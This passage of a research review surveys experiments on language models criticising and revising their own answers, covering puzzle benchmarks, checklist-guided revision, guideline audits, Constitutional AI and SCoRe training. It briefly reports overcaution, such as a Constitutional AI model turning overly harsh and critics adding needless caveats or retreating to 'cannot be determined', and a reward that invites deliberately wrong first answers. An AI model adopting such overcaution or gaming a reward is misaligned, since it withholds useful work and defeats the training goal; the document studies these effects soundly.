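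Differences within BBEH are more informative because the prompts there were similar. Two language models rated each kind of puzzle for how easy its answers are to check and how much reasoning it takes. Average gains tended to rise with both ratings, with rank correlations of 0.65 for checkability and 0.54 for reasoning (0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings). Accuracy before revision was almost unrelated to the gain (0.05).

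Scores tended to fall on puzzles with low ratings on both measures. Film recommendation, for example, lost 4.3 points. But zebra puzzles, where the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house, gained the most (16.2 points) despite a checkability rating of only 36 out of 100. For Gemini 3 Pro alone, checkability hardly predicted the gain (0.13).

### Revising without a reason

In Codenames, one player, the spymaster, gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words on the table and away from others. There is no list of conditions to check the clue against. Only the spymaster revised in these experiments. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in 98.7% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. In Hangman, it changed only 2.1% of its moves.

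Stav and colleagues suggest that when a task has no clear standard of correctness, asking a model to revise can encourage it to make replacements for their own sake. They tested only improvements for significance, so Haiku's lower score may be due to chance. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite replaced 85.0% of its clues and reliably improved, so frequent replacement is not always harmful. Still, a critic that replaces nearly every clue can't be separating good clues from bad ones.

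*Reflection or Re-Generation?* shows the harm more clearly in an experiment with film reviews. Five models read 908 reviews, guessed each one's rating on a scale from 1 to 10, and then reconsidered their guesses. All five moved further from the true ratings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average squared error rose from 1.59 to 2.06, while that of human annotators on the same task fell from 2.43 to 2.00. When reconsidering, the models may have drifted towards the ratings they give by default.

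A theory can give a critic a reason to leave a good draft alone if the critic is told to object only when the draft breaches the theory. When the theory permits many plans, as in Leventov's proposal, a critic told just to improve the plan is in much the same position as the spymaster.

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* compared five revision prompts on yes-or-no reading questions. All five lowered the average accuracy of 11 models, and the neutral prompt lowered it least. Stronger requests to change the answer did more harm because they made more additional right answers wrong than wrong answers right.

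One remedy is to use signs such as the model's confidence to select which answers to revise. For Qwen2.5-7B, revising every answer cut accuracy on the reading questions from 80.8% to 72.3%, but revising only selected answers raised it to 86.0%. Selection can also block useful revisions. Revising every answer raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy on questions about cause and effect from 56.1% to 83.7%, but with selection it stayed at 56.1%.

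### Whether stronger models make deeper errors

A stronger model makes fewer errors, but the ones that remain may be harder to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) gave three models 500 of the harder problems from a school maths test, then asked each to correct its wrong answers. GPT-3.5, with 66% accuracy, corrected 45 of its 168 errors (26.8%). DeepSeek, with 94% accuracy, corrected 5 of 30 (16.7%). Three more corrections by DeepSeek would have almost closed this gap. The difference was much clearer after up to three rounds, when GPT-3.5 had corrected 67.9% of its errors and DeepSeek 20.0%.

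Li's explanation is that stronger models make "deeper" errors, such as misunderstanding the problem, while weaker ones more often make arithmetic mistakes. The direct evidence is weak because the models classified their own errors, and DeepSeek's shares for the three types (44%, 33% and 22%) cannot come from 30 errors, though they would fit nine.

The same pattern can arise just because the stronger model has already solved everything except the hard problems. Suppose that 80 of 100 problems are ordinary and 20 are hard, and that both models solve 10% of the hard ones. The weaker model solves 80% of the ordinary problems and the stronger model solves all of them. The weaker model then starts with 34 errors, 16 of them on ordinary problems, while the stronger model starts with 18, all on hard problems.

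If revision is just another attempt, it fixes 43% of the weaker model's errors and 10% of the stronger model's. Three attempts produce at least one right answer for 61% of the weaker model's errors and 27% of the stronger model's, which is close to what Li found. In this example, the stronger model does at least as well on every problem, and neither model makes a deeper kind of mistake than the other.

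Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing the models only on problems that both got wrong, or by having each model revise the other's errors, but Li did neither. Weaker models have no consistent advantage in other results. Gemini Pro, the strongest model in the experiments by Stav and colleagues, fixed all seven of its satisfiability errors. It also fixed 25% of its errors on multiple-choice BBEH, the second-highest share among the five models, but only 9% on open BBEH questions, the lowest share.

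In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, a model that initially solved 80% of the full version of Li's maths test repaired 48.1% of its errors, while one that initially solved 17% repaired 35.0%. The two may have had different prompts and settings. The remaining errors seem to matter more than the model's strength. The difficulty of the problems left unsolved is enough to explain Li's figures, without assuming a special kind of error.

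Li also tested hints about the location of the error. The hints lowered the share of errors corrected by GPT-3.5 (to 15.5%) and Claude 3 Haiku (from 29.1% to 12.8%). Li reports that they hurt DeepSeek too, but its corrections rose from five to eight. The hints were the models' own guesses, which may have pointed to the wrong step. Hints that give the correct location can help, according to a 2024 study by Tyen and colleagues that *AhaPro* (2026) cites.

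Evidence is mixed on whether a critique helps more than simply trying again. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) found that an explicit critique improved revision in most settings, especially for weaker models. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), however, the accuracy of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B gradually fell over repeated revisions, while a vote among independent attempts kept improving. The model's earlier mistakes stayed in the context and biased later answers towards them.

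### Criticism with a checklist

A critic may fail because it doesn't know the criteria an answer must meet, or because it knows them but can't apply them. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) came close to separating these causes. It tested 34 models on 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including law, maths and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten criteria, and an answer passes only if GPT-4.1 judges that it meets all of them.

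Each model wrote an answer and could revise it four times. It received no feedback in the unaided version, while in the guided version it was told which criteria its last answer had failed. A third version, run with two of the models, showed them the whole checklist but left them to find the failures themselves. The table gives the percentage of answers that passed.

| Model | First answer | Unaided | Whole checklist | Failed criteria named |
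|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 75.8 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | | 79.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | | 91.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7 | 4.6 | 48.2 | 69.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | | 30.1 |

Across all 34 models, four unaided revisions changed scores by between −2.5 and +2.6 points. Most models stopped before using all their turns, even though fewer than a third of the best model's answers passed. DeepSeek-R1 reasoned much less after its first answer and mostly confirmed what it had written. Unaided revision helped some models more in law, where Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0.

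The checklist serves as the theory here. Showing it to Gemini and the larger Llama model produced about 70% of the gain that came from telling them exactly which criteria they had failed. This is encouraging for a loop that puts a theory in the context, since both models could find many of their own failures once they had the checklist.

There are two reasons for caution. The models did not have the checklist when they wrote their first answers, so they might have done as well if they had used it from the start. And for most problems, language models wrote the checklist from a reference answer, so some criteria may reveal part of the solution.

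The improvement was also mostly limited to the stated criteria. When Lee and colleagues told the models about only half of their failures, the models corrected those and still struggled with the rest. Even accurate criticism does not always work. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) cites experiments in which models kept wrong answers despite targeted critiques from a critic with access to the correct answers.

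### What the critic knows

A model that critiques from memory can check claims only against what it has learned. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it, so for a while self-critique could have caught some of their errors. When the researchers then trained them on a changed answer, the models answered open questions with the new one but often accepted both the old and the new when checking. A critic like this could approve a claim from an outdated edition of a textbook.

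GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash went through similar stages on real facts. For the least documented facts, such as old lottery draws, neither model could produce or check the answer. For basketball scores from around 2013, GPT-5.4 produced the right score 50% of the time, accepted 80% of right scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones.

At these rates, a loop that redraws until the critic approves would end on the right score about 87% of the time. That is probably optimistic, because a model's own wrong answers are likely harder for it to reject than the altered scores in the test. Song and colleagues had models judge their own trivia answers and found almost no gain. More reasoning effort did not close the gap between producing and checking, and it made the OpenAI models more likely to accept both right and wrong statements.

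Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, measured how well a critic's approval indicates that an answer is correct. One model, the prover, answers a question and breaks its argument into three to five claims. Another, the verifier, can challenge a claim, accept the argument or reject it. The table compares the accuracy of answers the verifier accepted unchanged with that of all other answers. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

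| Test | Prover | Verifier | Accepted unchanged | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Same model | 83.9% | 70.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.2% | 52.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2% | 22.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.4% | 37.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0% | 31.0% |

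Answers that Haiku approved were more likely to be correct than those it rejected on GPQA Diamond, but less likely on Humanity's Last Exam. Sedoc and colleagues think Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it could not evaluate. The strongest pair did distinguish right answers from wrong ones, though 41% of the answers its verifier accepted were wrong.

When Sonnet both answered and verified in a single response, its approval distinguished right answers from wrong ones less than half as well as when Haiku was the verifier. Sonnet also accepted every answer unless the prompt required at least one challenge. These tests depend heavily on knowledge that the questions don't supply, so a critic with the relevant textbook in its context might do better.

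### Conditions that favour self-critique

These studies support five conditions, none of which is sufficient alone:

| Condition | Evidence for it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| The critic can check the answer part by part | Satisfiability had the largest gains and the fewest spoiled answers | GPT-4 failed on the easily checked Game of 24 |
| The critic has the standard in front of it | With the checklist, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8%, against 31.3% without | The checklist might have helped the first draft as much |
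| The critic knows enough to judge the claims | On Humanity's Last Exam, only the strongest pair's approval clearly separated right from wrong | 41% of the answers accepted in that pair were wrong |
| The loop leaves sound drafts alone | Selective revision took Qwen2.5-7B to 86.0%, against 72.3% for revising everything | The selection rule blocked large gains for Qwen3-Coder-30B |
| The model can solve the problems it got wrong | Mistral almost never solved Wordle, and revision did not help it | Nobody has yet separated hard problems from "deep" errors |

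## Tests against theories and sources written in prose

People or language models have to judge whether a plan for settling a strike conforms to an ethics textbook, because no program can decide this. They usually judge one claim at a time. The experiments closest to this case use news articles, medical guidelines or research papers as the theory. These are shorter and more specific than Leventov's textbooks, but the critic still has to decide whether one piece of prose supports another.

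### Removing unsupported claims one at a time

In the usual method, a program or a language model splits the draft into separate factual claims and finds the parts of the source relevant to each one. A critic then decides whether the source supports each claim, and an editor deletes or rewrites the unsupported claims.

An early example, *RARR* (2022), searched for evidence about a finished text, checked the text against that evidence, and edited it where they disagreed. In one case shown in the paper, it corrects the time and year of Eliud Kipchoge's marathon record and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. The evaluation measured how well sources supported the edited text and how much of the original was kept.

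In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023), Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues had a single model draft an answer, write questions that would expose mistakes in it, answer those questions, and revise the draft. The model answers the questions independently so that one response doesn't bias another. The method doesn't help when the model never learned the fact. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) tried it on formation energies (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements). The error rate was 29.5% with the method and 31.3% without it, which the researchers count as no improvement.

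Giving the critic a source removes that obstacle, but the critic still has to read the source correctly. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared a critic's verdicts with passages that people had marked as unsupported. The critic was an open model, Qwen-2.5-32B, and the claims came from 916 answers that another model had flagged as suspicious. The comparison covers the 6,921 claims that the researchers could match to the human marks:

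| Human judgement | Critic flagged | Critic accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 1,035 | 171 |
| Supported | 1,549 | 4,166 |

Deleting every flagged claim would reduce the share of unsupported claims from 17% to 4%. It would also delete 27% of the supported claims, removing three supported claims for every two unsupported ones.

They also tried replacing a flagged claim with the closest text from the source, and having a model rewrite it. One answer stated that a woman was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison, but the source did not support the date. Deletion removed the whole claim, while the other two methods kept the prison term. Across all the answers, deletion kept 62% of claims, substitution 72% and rewriting 79%. However, a claim could count as kept even if its content changed. In one restaurant description, substitution replaced a claim about the atmosphere with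 a sentence about the menu.

### An audit against medical guidelines

Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, tracked claims until the critique-and-revision loop ended. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions from memory. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, checked each claim against passages from four European heart guidelines, and GPT-5.4 rewrote the rejected claims, for up to three rounds. The critic could also label a claim unverifiable, and the loop left those claims unchanged, so it required only that claims not contradict the passages.

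The researchers ran this with four ways of finding passages, three times each, for 1,920 runs in total. They then audited all 606 first-round rejections by hand, and a doctor confirmed the ones they classed as real errors. Only 284 rejections (47%) were of real errors. After grouping repeats, 160 distinct claims remained:

| What the critic rejected | Claims | Correct at the end | Weakened | Wrong after rewriting | Other |
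|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A contradiction of the guideline | 59 | 38 | 8 | 4 | 9 |
| A claim that agrees with the guideline | 75 | 18 | 17 | 15 | 25 |
| A true claim from another source | 18 | 3 | 11 | 0 | 4 |
| A claim from another version of the guideline | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The loop corrected most of the real errors, but it also made 15 correct claims wrong. It weakened 11 of the 18 true claims from other sources until the critic no longer flagged them, although the guidelines did not contradict them.

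Masimov and colleagues report that 1.7% of final answers still contained genuine errors, counting only claims that the critic was still rejecting at the end. To estimate how many errors the critic had missed, the doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing any verdicts. The result implies that about 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, with a wide margin of error (0.7% to 6.7%). That is roughly 450 of 14,274 accepted claims, or about one error for every four answers.

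The editor seems more reliable than the critic when the evidence is clear. In *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026), a Qwen model repaired all 33 of its unsupported claims after receiving evidence against them, and none after an uninformative reply. When the evidence is less clear, revision can cycle without settling on an answer, as it did with the nurses' rota. In *VERGE* (2026), which used a loop to extract symptoms from clinical notes, 59 of the 367 claims that entered revision kept switching between labels until the five-round limit.

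Separate instructions for each kind of fault may limit the damage. *Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations* (2026) instructs its editor model to correct flagged claims that contradict the input, keep those that the input supports, and remove those that the editor can't verify. The editor must leave unflagged claims alone, apart from small edits for coherence. Under these rules, the editor would still delete the panic buying from the coffee forecast, but it couldn't rewrite the price.

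### Reviewing without the evidence

A model reviewing its own text may also object to a claim because it hasn't seen the evidence. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave models single paragraphs from 20 computer science papers, without the rest of the paper. In each of three rounds, the model reviewed the paragraph as a peer reviewer would, then revised it to answer the review. A claim counts as retracted if the revision states that it doesn't hold or that nobody has shown it. The figures are percentages of the claims in the original paragraphs.

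| Model | Retracted after round 1 | Retracted after round 3 | Missing after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10.8 | 10.2 | 27 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 18.3 | 19.1 | 30 |
| GPT-6-astra | 25.3 | 17.4 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.2 | 4.6 | 24 |

The three models tested with a polishing-only prompt retracted 0.2% of claims after three rounds. A language model did all the counting, and its agreement with other models was lower on retractions than on added qualifications.

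Many of the retractions may have been justified. Two PhD students checked a set of single rewrites by GPT-6-astra against the full papers. They agreed that 28 changes to claims were warranted and 10 were unnecessary. All 20 changes to claims that both students considered overstated or contradicted were warranted, and all four changes to supported claims were unnecessary. The students also agreed that 36 of 60 caveats added by the models gave a careful reader no new information. Nobody checked the three-round revisions this way, although retractions were more common in them.

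The wording of the request also matters. GPT-6-astra added 0.77 unsupported caveats per 100 words when asked for a paragraph that would hold up under peer review, and 0.39 when asked to make each claim as strong as the evidence warranted. The second wording suits a refinement loop meant to bring text into line with a theory, because understating what the theory implies is also a mistake.

### When the theory contradicts what the model has learned

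*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) distinguishes faithfulness from truth with the example of a document that names the previous holder of an office when the model has learned the name of the current one. A conformity loop has to favor the old name, so both the generator and the critic must follow the document over what they have learned.

How often models follow a supplied text over their own memory varies. Huang reviews experiments that replaced a name in a passage, where the answer could depend on who or what the passage was about, as well as on what it said. In other experiments, researchers wrote a complete, coherent account that contradicted the model's memory, and models were highly receptive to it when it was the only outside account they had. A textbook is more like the coherent account, which is encouraging. But following a textbook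 also means drawing conclusions from it, and a model might accept an unfamiliar law and still predict the familiar result.

The cardiology audit offers a little evidence on whether a critique round helps. Eight of the rejected claims followed a different version of the guideline from the one the critic had, and six of them ended up correct. However, GPT-5.4 had written its answers without seeing the guideline, so this doesn't show what happens when a model is given the theory but still answers from memory.

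Researchers can alter the coffee economy to test that directly. Suppose buyers want more coffee as its price rises, so that demand is $2P - 20$ and supply is still $10 + P$. The two amounts match at $P = 30$. After the frost takes 15 sacks from supply at every price, $2P - 20 = -5 + P$, and the matching price is 15. In this theory the frost halves the price, but a model relying on ordinary experience would predict a rise. Researchers could give a model many altered theories like this one and count how many of its predictions follow the theory before and after a critique. They would also need to count the correct drafts that the critic changes to fit common sense, and to compare the critique with a second attempt made without one.

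### Critics guided by law, ethics and psychology

*Trustworthy AI Through Dual-Role Reasoning* (Li-Chen, Lobo-Santos and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment most like Leventov's proposal in subject matter. Six models each wrote a draft as a helpful assistant and then, in the same response, assessed it as a legal, ethical or psychological evaluator. A fourth evaluator reflected on the draft without a theory.

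The tests were 1,100 questions about people from various social groups, 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and 480 harmful requests. The first two sets have answer keys. GPT-5 graded the responses to the harmful requests, and one of the researchers checked 100 outputs. The table shows averages over the six models, with changes in percentage points. Its last column excludes responses that skipped the required format.

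| Evaluator | Social groups | Misconceptions | Harmful requests answered, draft → final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | +0.6 | +1.7 | 53% → 19% |
| Legal | +0.7 | +2.4 | 48% → 21% |
| Psychological | −1.5 | +3.3 | 49% → 24% |
| No theory | +0.8 | +0.9 | 44% → 35% |

All three theories reduced harmful answers more than plain reflection did. The drop was larger partly because the drafts were worse to begin with, but the final rates of harmful answers were also lower.

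The psychological evaluator improved results on the questions about misconceptions but worsened them on the questions about social groups. With Gemma 27B, it turned 59 wrong answers about social groups into right ones and 126 right answers into wrong ones. In 122 of those 126 cases, the model switched to "cannot be determined". In one example, one neighbour is unemployed and the other is an engineer at a large tech company, and the question is which of them works as a developer. The model first chose the engineer, as expected, but the critic's objection was that an engineer isn't necessarily a developer.

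The critic's objections can also rest on made-up facts, as in one revision that Li-Chen and colleagues present as a successful correction. Asked for the most recent US president who had not been *Time* magazine's Person of the Year, the model correctly answered Gerald Ford. The critic objected that Ford had received the title in 1974, and the final answer was Donald Trump. Ford never received the title, and Trump received it in 2016.

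None of these scores measures conformity to a theory. The prompts named seven or eight tools for each theory, such as "Utilitarian Calculus", and left the model to supply the content from memory. They also gave each evaluator a personality, and the psychologist's sceptical personality might alone explain many of the "cannot be determined" answers. A test of Leventov's idea would put a full text in the model's context and have people who know the text judge whether the final answers follow from it.

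### Turning criticisms into tests

One way to guard against invented objections is to accept only those that a program can confirm. *CriticAL* (Li, Vajipey and colleagues, 2024) does this for statistical models, which are theories precise enough to generate artificial data. A language model reads the theory and a description of the real data, then writes its criticisms as short programs. Each program computes a number $T$ that should differ between the real and artificial data if the criticism is right.

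Suppose the coffee theory includes some random variation, and a critic suspects that it overlooks panic buying. The critic can write a program that computes the average price in the week after a frost report. The system runs it on the real prices $Y$ and on $m$ sets of prices $Y_1, \dots, Y_m$ simulated from the theory, then works out how often the theory produces a value at least as high as the real one:

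$$p \approx \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\left[T(Y_i) \ge T(Y)\right].$$

The bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If only one of 1,000 simulated sets reaches the real average, $p = 0.001$, and the prices are hard to explain with the theory.

A critic that makes many objections will sometimes appear right by chance. With 24 independent tests at the usual threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{24} \approx 71\%$. Li and colleagues therefore use a Bonferroni correction, which in effect divides the threshold by the number of tests. The panic-buying criticism still passes at the corrected threshold of about 0.002.

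One experiment used artificial data in which a house's radon level depended on the local uranium level and the floor where radon was measured. The theory left out the floor, and the data included two irrelevant columns as distractors. Of 20 criticisms, five passed the test. Four identified the floor, and the fifth pointed out a real but less specific fault. An ordinary language-model critic often led the editor to add every available column, including the irrelevant ones. In further tests with artificial data, the false alarm rate stayed close to the chosen threshold.

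The criticisms also led to better theories. On real datasets, the best revised model predicted held-out data clearly better than the original in 82% of cases and clearly worse in 6%. Because the critic enforced agreement with data rather than with an approved theory, this comparison doesn't settle Leventov's suspicion that removing what theories can't justify would somewhat reduce a model's predictive skill.

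CriticAL tests whether a theory fits data, not whether a text follows a theory. Its statistical tests need artificial data generated from the theory, so they can't be applied to a source such as an ethics textbook, which can't generate any. The tests also only filter the faults that the critic proposes, so they can't find one it missed.

Some faults in a prose argument are still simple enough for a program to check. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, worked with argument graphs, which are diagrams of the statements in a text and how they support or attack one another. They propose checking each graph in layers:

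1. A program checks its structure, for example that no statement ends up supporting itself and that every quoted statement appears in the source.
2. A solver works out whether the main claim survives the attacks on it.
3. A language model judges what is left, such as whether the graph captures the meaning of the text.
4. Several models debate the uncertain cases, and people decide those that remain.

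The tests covered the program and a language-model reviewer, but not the solver or the debate. They used 112 graphs drawn up by people, and copies of those graphs with 404 structural faults planted in them. The program catches every such fault by design. Gemini 3.7 Flash caught at least 96% of the faults of each type, but it also objected to 11 of the 112 correct graphs, and its verdict on 6% of the correct graphs changed when it saw the same graph again. The graphs had at most about ten elements, so Gemini might do worse on longer arguments.

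In a separate test, Gemini generated graphs itself. It never broke a rule when the format listed the allowed values. For one field, the format named a standard list of argument types but didn't include it, so the program had no list to check the types against. In that field, 27 of 385 arguments contained a type that isn't on the standard list.

A loop that uses textbooks could borrow the first layer. If a plan's explanation had to cite a passage for every claim, a program could confirm that each passage exists and that the reasoning isn't circular. The critic would then only have to judge whether the passages support the claims, which is the part that went wrong in the cardiology audit.

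### Scoring theories by their predictions

Another way to avoid judging prose against prose is to wait and see whether the predictions come true. *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale* (Jansen, Clark and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1 to write 2,856 small theories about AI research. Each contained one or two laws, the conditions under which they should hold, and the evidence for them. The model wrote some theories from memory and others from up to 100 papers, then criticised and revised each one.

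A language model then derived about five predictions from each law and searched for papers from the following six months that tested them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether each of 4,554 papers supported a prediction, contradicted it or was irrelevant to it.

| Instruction | Basis | Laws with a relevant test | Support where tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be accurate | Memory | 45% | 88% |
| Be accurate | Papers | 51% | 90% |
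| Be novel | Memory | 4% | 34% |
| Be novel | Papers | 16% | 61% |

Reading the literature helped most when the goal was originality. But most of the novel laws remain untested, and scientists publish failures less often than successes, which probably raises all the scores. Jansen and colleagues also didn't measure the effect of the self-criticism step.

As the coffee forecast showed, an accurate prediction can still violate the theory. The method of Jansen and colleagues has a related gap, because its scoring doesn't check whether a prediction follows from its law. If the model fills in a prediction from its general knowledge of the field, the scoring credits the law with something it doesn't imply. A conformity test would have to check that the prediction follows from the law, whether or not the prediction came true.

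### When the grader may share the critic's errors

Many of these results depend on a language model as the final judge. Suppose a draft contains 20 unsupported claims, and the critic catches 15, which are then fixed. A grader that misses exactly the same claims as the critic would find none of the remaining five, and its perfect score would show only that it agrees with the critic. A grader that misses a quarter of such claims at random would find about four of the five.

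Real models fall in between. Masimov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge the 606 rejections again, with the same passages and prompt. It repeated 113 of the 235 mistaken objections to claims that agreed with the guideline. GPT-5.4 had also written the answers, so it may have been biased toward accepting them. The section on self-preference discusses this bias.

Mulakkayala and colleagues used three different models to grade their repaired answers. The table gives the percentage of answers in which each grader found unsupported content:

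| Grader | Original | Deletion | Substitution | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 93.6 | 54.4 | 61.9 | 65.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91.4 | 65.3 | 69.1 | 70.5 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 99.2 | 95.0 | 96.4 | 97.7 |

All three rank the methods in the same order, so the order is fairly trustworthy, but the improvement from deletion ranges from 4 to 39 points.

A sample of human judgements can sometimes correct such figures. If a grader flags a share $a$ of the faulty answers and a share $b$ of the sound ones, and flags a share $r$ overall, then the true share of faulty answers is

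$$\tau = \frac{r - b}{a - b}.$$

For Qwen on the original answers, $a$ is about 0.98 and $b$ is 0.74. After deletion, $r$ is 0.544, which gives an impossible $\tau \approx -0.84$, so the grader's error rates on the original answers can't hold for the edited ones. The grader may flag short answers less often, or the human annotators may have missed some faults that deletion then removed. Either way, the human-annotated sample has to include revised texts.

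Results also depend on the grader and its instructions. *One note in three* (2026) studied errors in clinical notes written by AI systems. Graders who were told to reject a reported error if they could defend the note at all upheld 4.3% of reports that text was under the wrong heading. A lenient grader upheld 88.5% of the same reports. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), one automatic checker found 28.8% of 2,000 claims unsupported and another found 11.0%, but only 8.7% were found unsupported by both.

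A grader can reward the faults that a loop introduces. When Liao and colleagues removed only the added caveats from revised paragraphs, model reviewers lowered their overall scores by 0.82 points out of 10, although the human check had found most such caveats redundant. Part of the drop may reflect other content lost with the caveats. Liao and colleagues also gave a model a summary of each paper's evidence and asked it to identify overstated claims. Two people checked 12 claims that the model had labelled overstated or contradicted, and they never both agreed with the label.

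Disagreement between models is still useful for deciding what people should check. In the cardiology study, the doctor found errors in 3 of the 11 accepted claims that the second model disputed, but in only 2 of the other 89.

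## Training models to criticise and revise, and systems that use such loops

Most of the critics described so far relied on prompting alone. Developers can also train a model to criticise and revise, which can directly change its keep rate and repair rate. What the model learns depends on the training signal, which determines which outputs are rewarded. This signal can come from known answers, an exact checker or another model. A signal from another model also passes on that model's mistakes.

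### Constitutional AI

In Anthropic's Constitutional AI experiments of 2022, Bai and colleagues started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. For each prompt:

1. The model answers.
2. A program picks one of 16 principles at random and asks the model to criticise its answer accordingly.
3. The model rewrites the answer to deal with the criticism.
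4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, each time with a newly drawn principle, until there are four revisions.

In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the first answer recommends an app. The critique is that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal, and the revised answer advises against it. Bai and colleagues produced revisions in this way for about 183,000 prompts, then fine-tuned a model on them (that is, trained it further), along with ordinary helpful answers so that it would stay useful. The resulting model answers without being shown a principle or writing a critique.

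Bai and colleagues scored the revisions with preference models, which learn from human comparisons to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Harmlessness scores rose with every revision, and helpfulness scores fell. Some of that fall was intended, since an answer that helps someone break into a network is in a sense helpful. When they read samples, they found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm, while the benefit of later ones was less obvious. They also warned that preference scores become less reliable at high values, so the later increases are weak evidence of further improvement.

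When the team skipped the critique and asked directly for a revision, small models did worse, but large ones did almost as well. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than the original responses. The revision request already included an instruction to remove harmful content, and that was apparently enough. Using more principles did not raise the harmlessness scores, though many of the 16 principles were very similar.

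In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a separate model chose the less harmful one according to a randomly drawn principle. Bai and colleagues trained a new preference model on these choices and on human comparisons for helpfulness. They then used its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely.

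Crowdworkers judged the resulting model less harmful than both the model trained only on revisions and models trained with human labels for harm. With too much training, it became overly harsh and added stock phrases, telling users they were "valid, valued, and cared for". The preference model evidently rewarded such phrases whether or not they suited the situation. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, as did making the training labels less confident. All these results measure how harmless the answers seemed, which is not quite the same as whether they followed the 16 principles.

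### Why a model can learn to leave its answers alone

To teach a model to correct itself, one could collect cases in which it turned a wrong answer into a right one, and fine-tune it on those. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, found that this works poorly. They tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition maths problems. The model answered each problem, received a standard message that there might be an error, and answered again. It wrote no separate critique. The signal came from known answers, which the model did not see in the tests. The figures are percentages of all problems:

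| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong answers made right | Right answers made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Fine-tuning on its own successful corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| The same, plus right answers that stay right | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Fine-tuning on wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
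| The same, plus right answers that stay right | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning (SCoRe) | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Training only on successful corrections gives a model no examples of when to stop revising, and the model kept changing right answers to wrong ones. Adding examples of right answers that stay right fixed this but taught the model to change too little. In the fifth row, it made no right answers wrong but also corrected none of the wrong ones.

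Ordinary reinforcement learning has a similar problem. A model can earn the full reward for its second answer either by correcting a wrong first answer or by getting the first answer right and repeating it. Both strategies do equally well on the training problems, but repeating is easier to learn. Kumar and colleagues call this tendency to repeat rather than correct "behaviour collapse".

Fine-tuned models also learn to fix the wrong mistakes, because the examples contain errors made before training, and training changes which errors the model makes. After fine-tuning on paired answers, Gemini 1.0 Pro could repair 59.8% of another model's faulty programs, up from 47.3% and close to the 60.6% reached with SCoRe. But when the fine-tuned model revised its own programs, the share that worked fell from 56.1% to 54.3%. With SCoRe, that share rose from 52.4% to 64.6%.

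SCoRe has two stages. The first rewards only the second answer and penalises the model if its first answers drift away from those it gave before training. Since it can't gain much by improving its first answer, it has to learn to make useful changes. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for progress. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the total, leaving aside a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, is

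$$r_1 + r_2 + \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1).$$

With $\alpha = 2$, for example, the reward is 3 for correcting a mistake, 2 for being right twice, 0 for being wrong twice, and −1 for spoiling a right answer. This gives the model an incentive to get the first answer wrong on purpose. It does not seem to have done so, since first answers were right 60.0% of the time with and without the bonus. The first stage and the bonus both helped. Revision gained 4.4 points with the full method, 2.2 without the first stage and 2.6 without the bonus.

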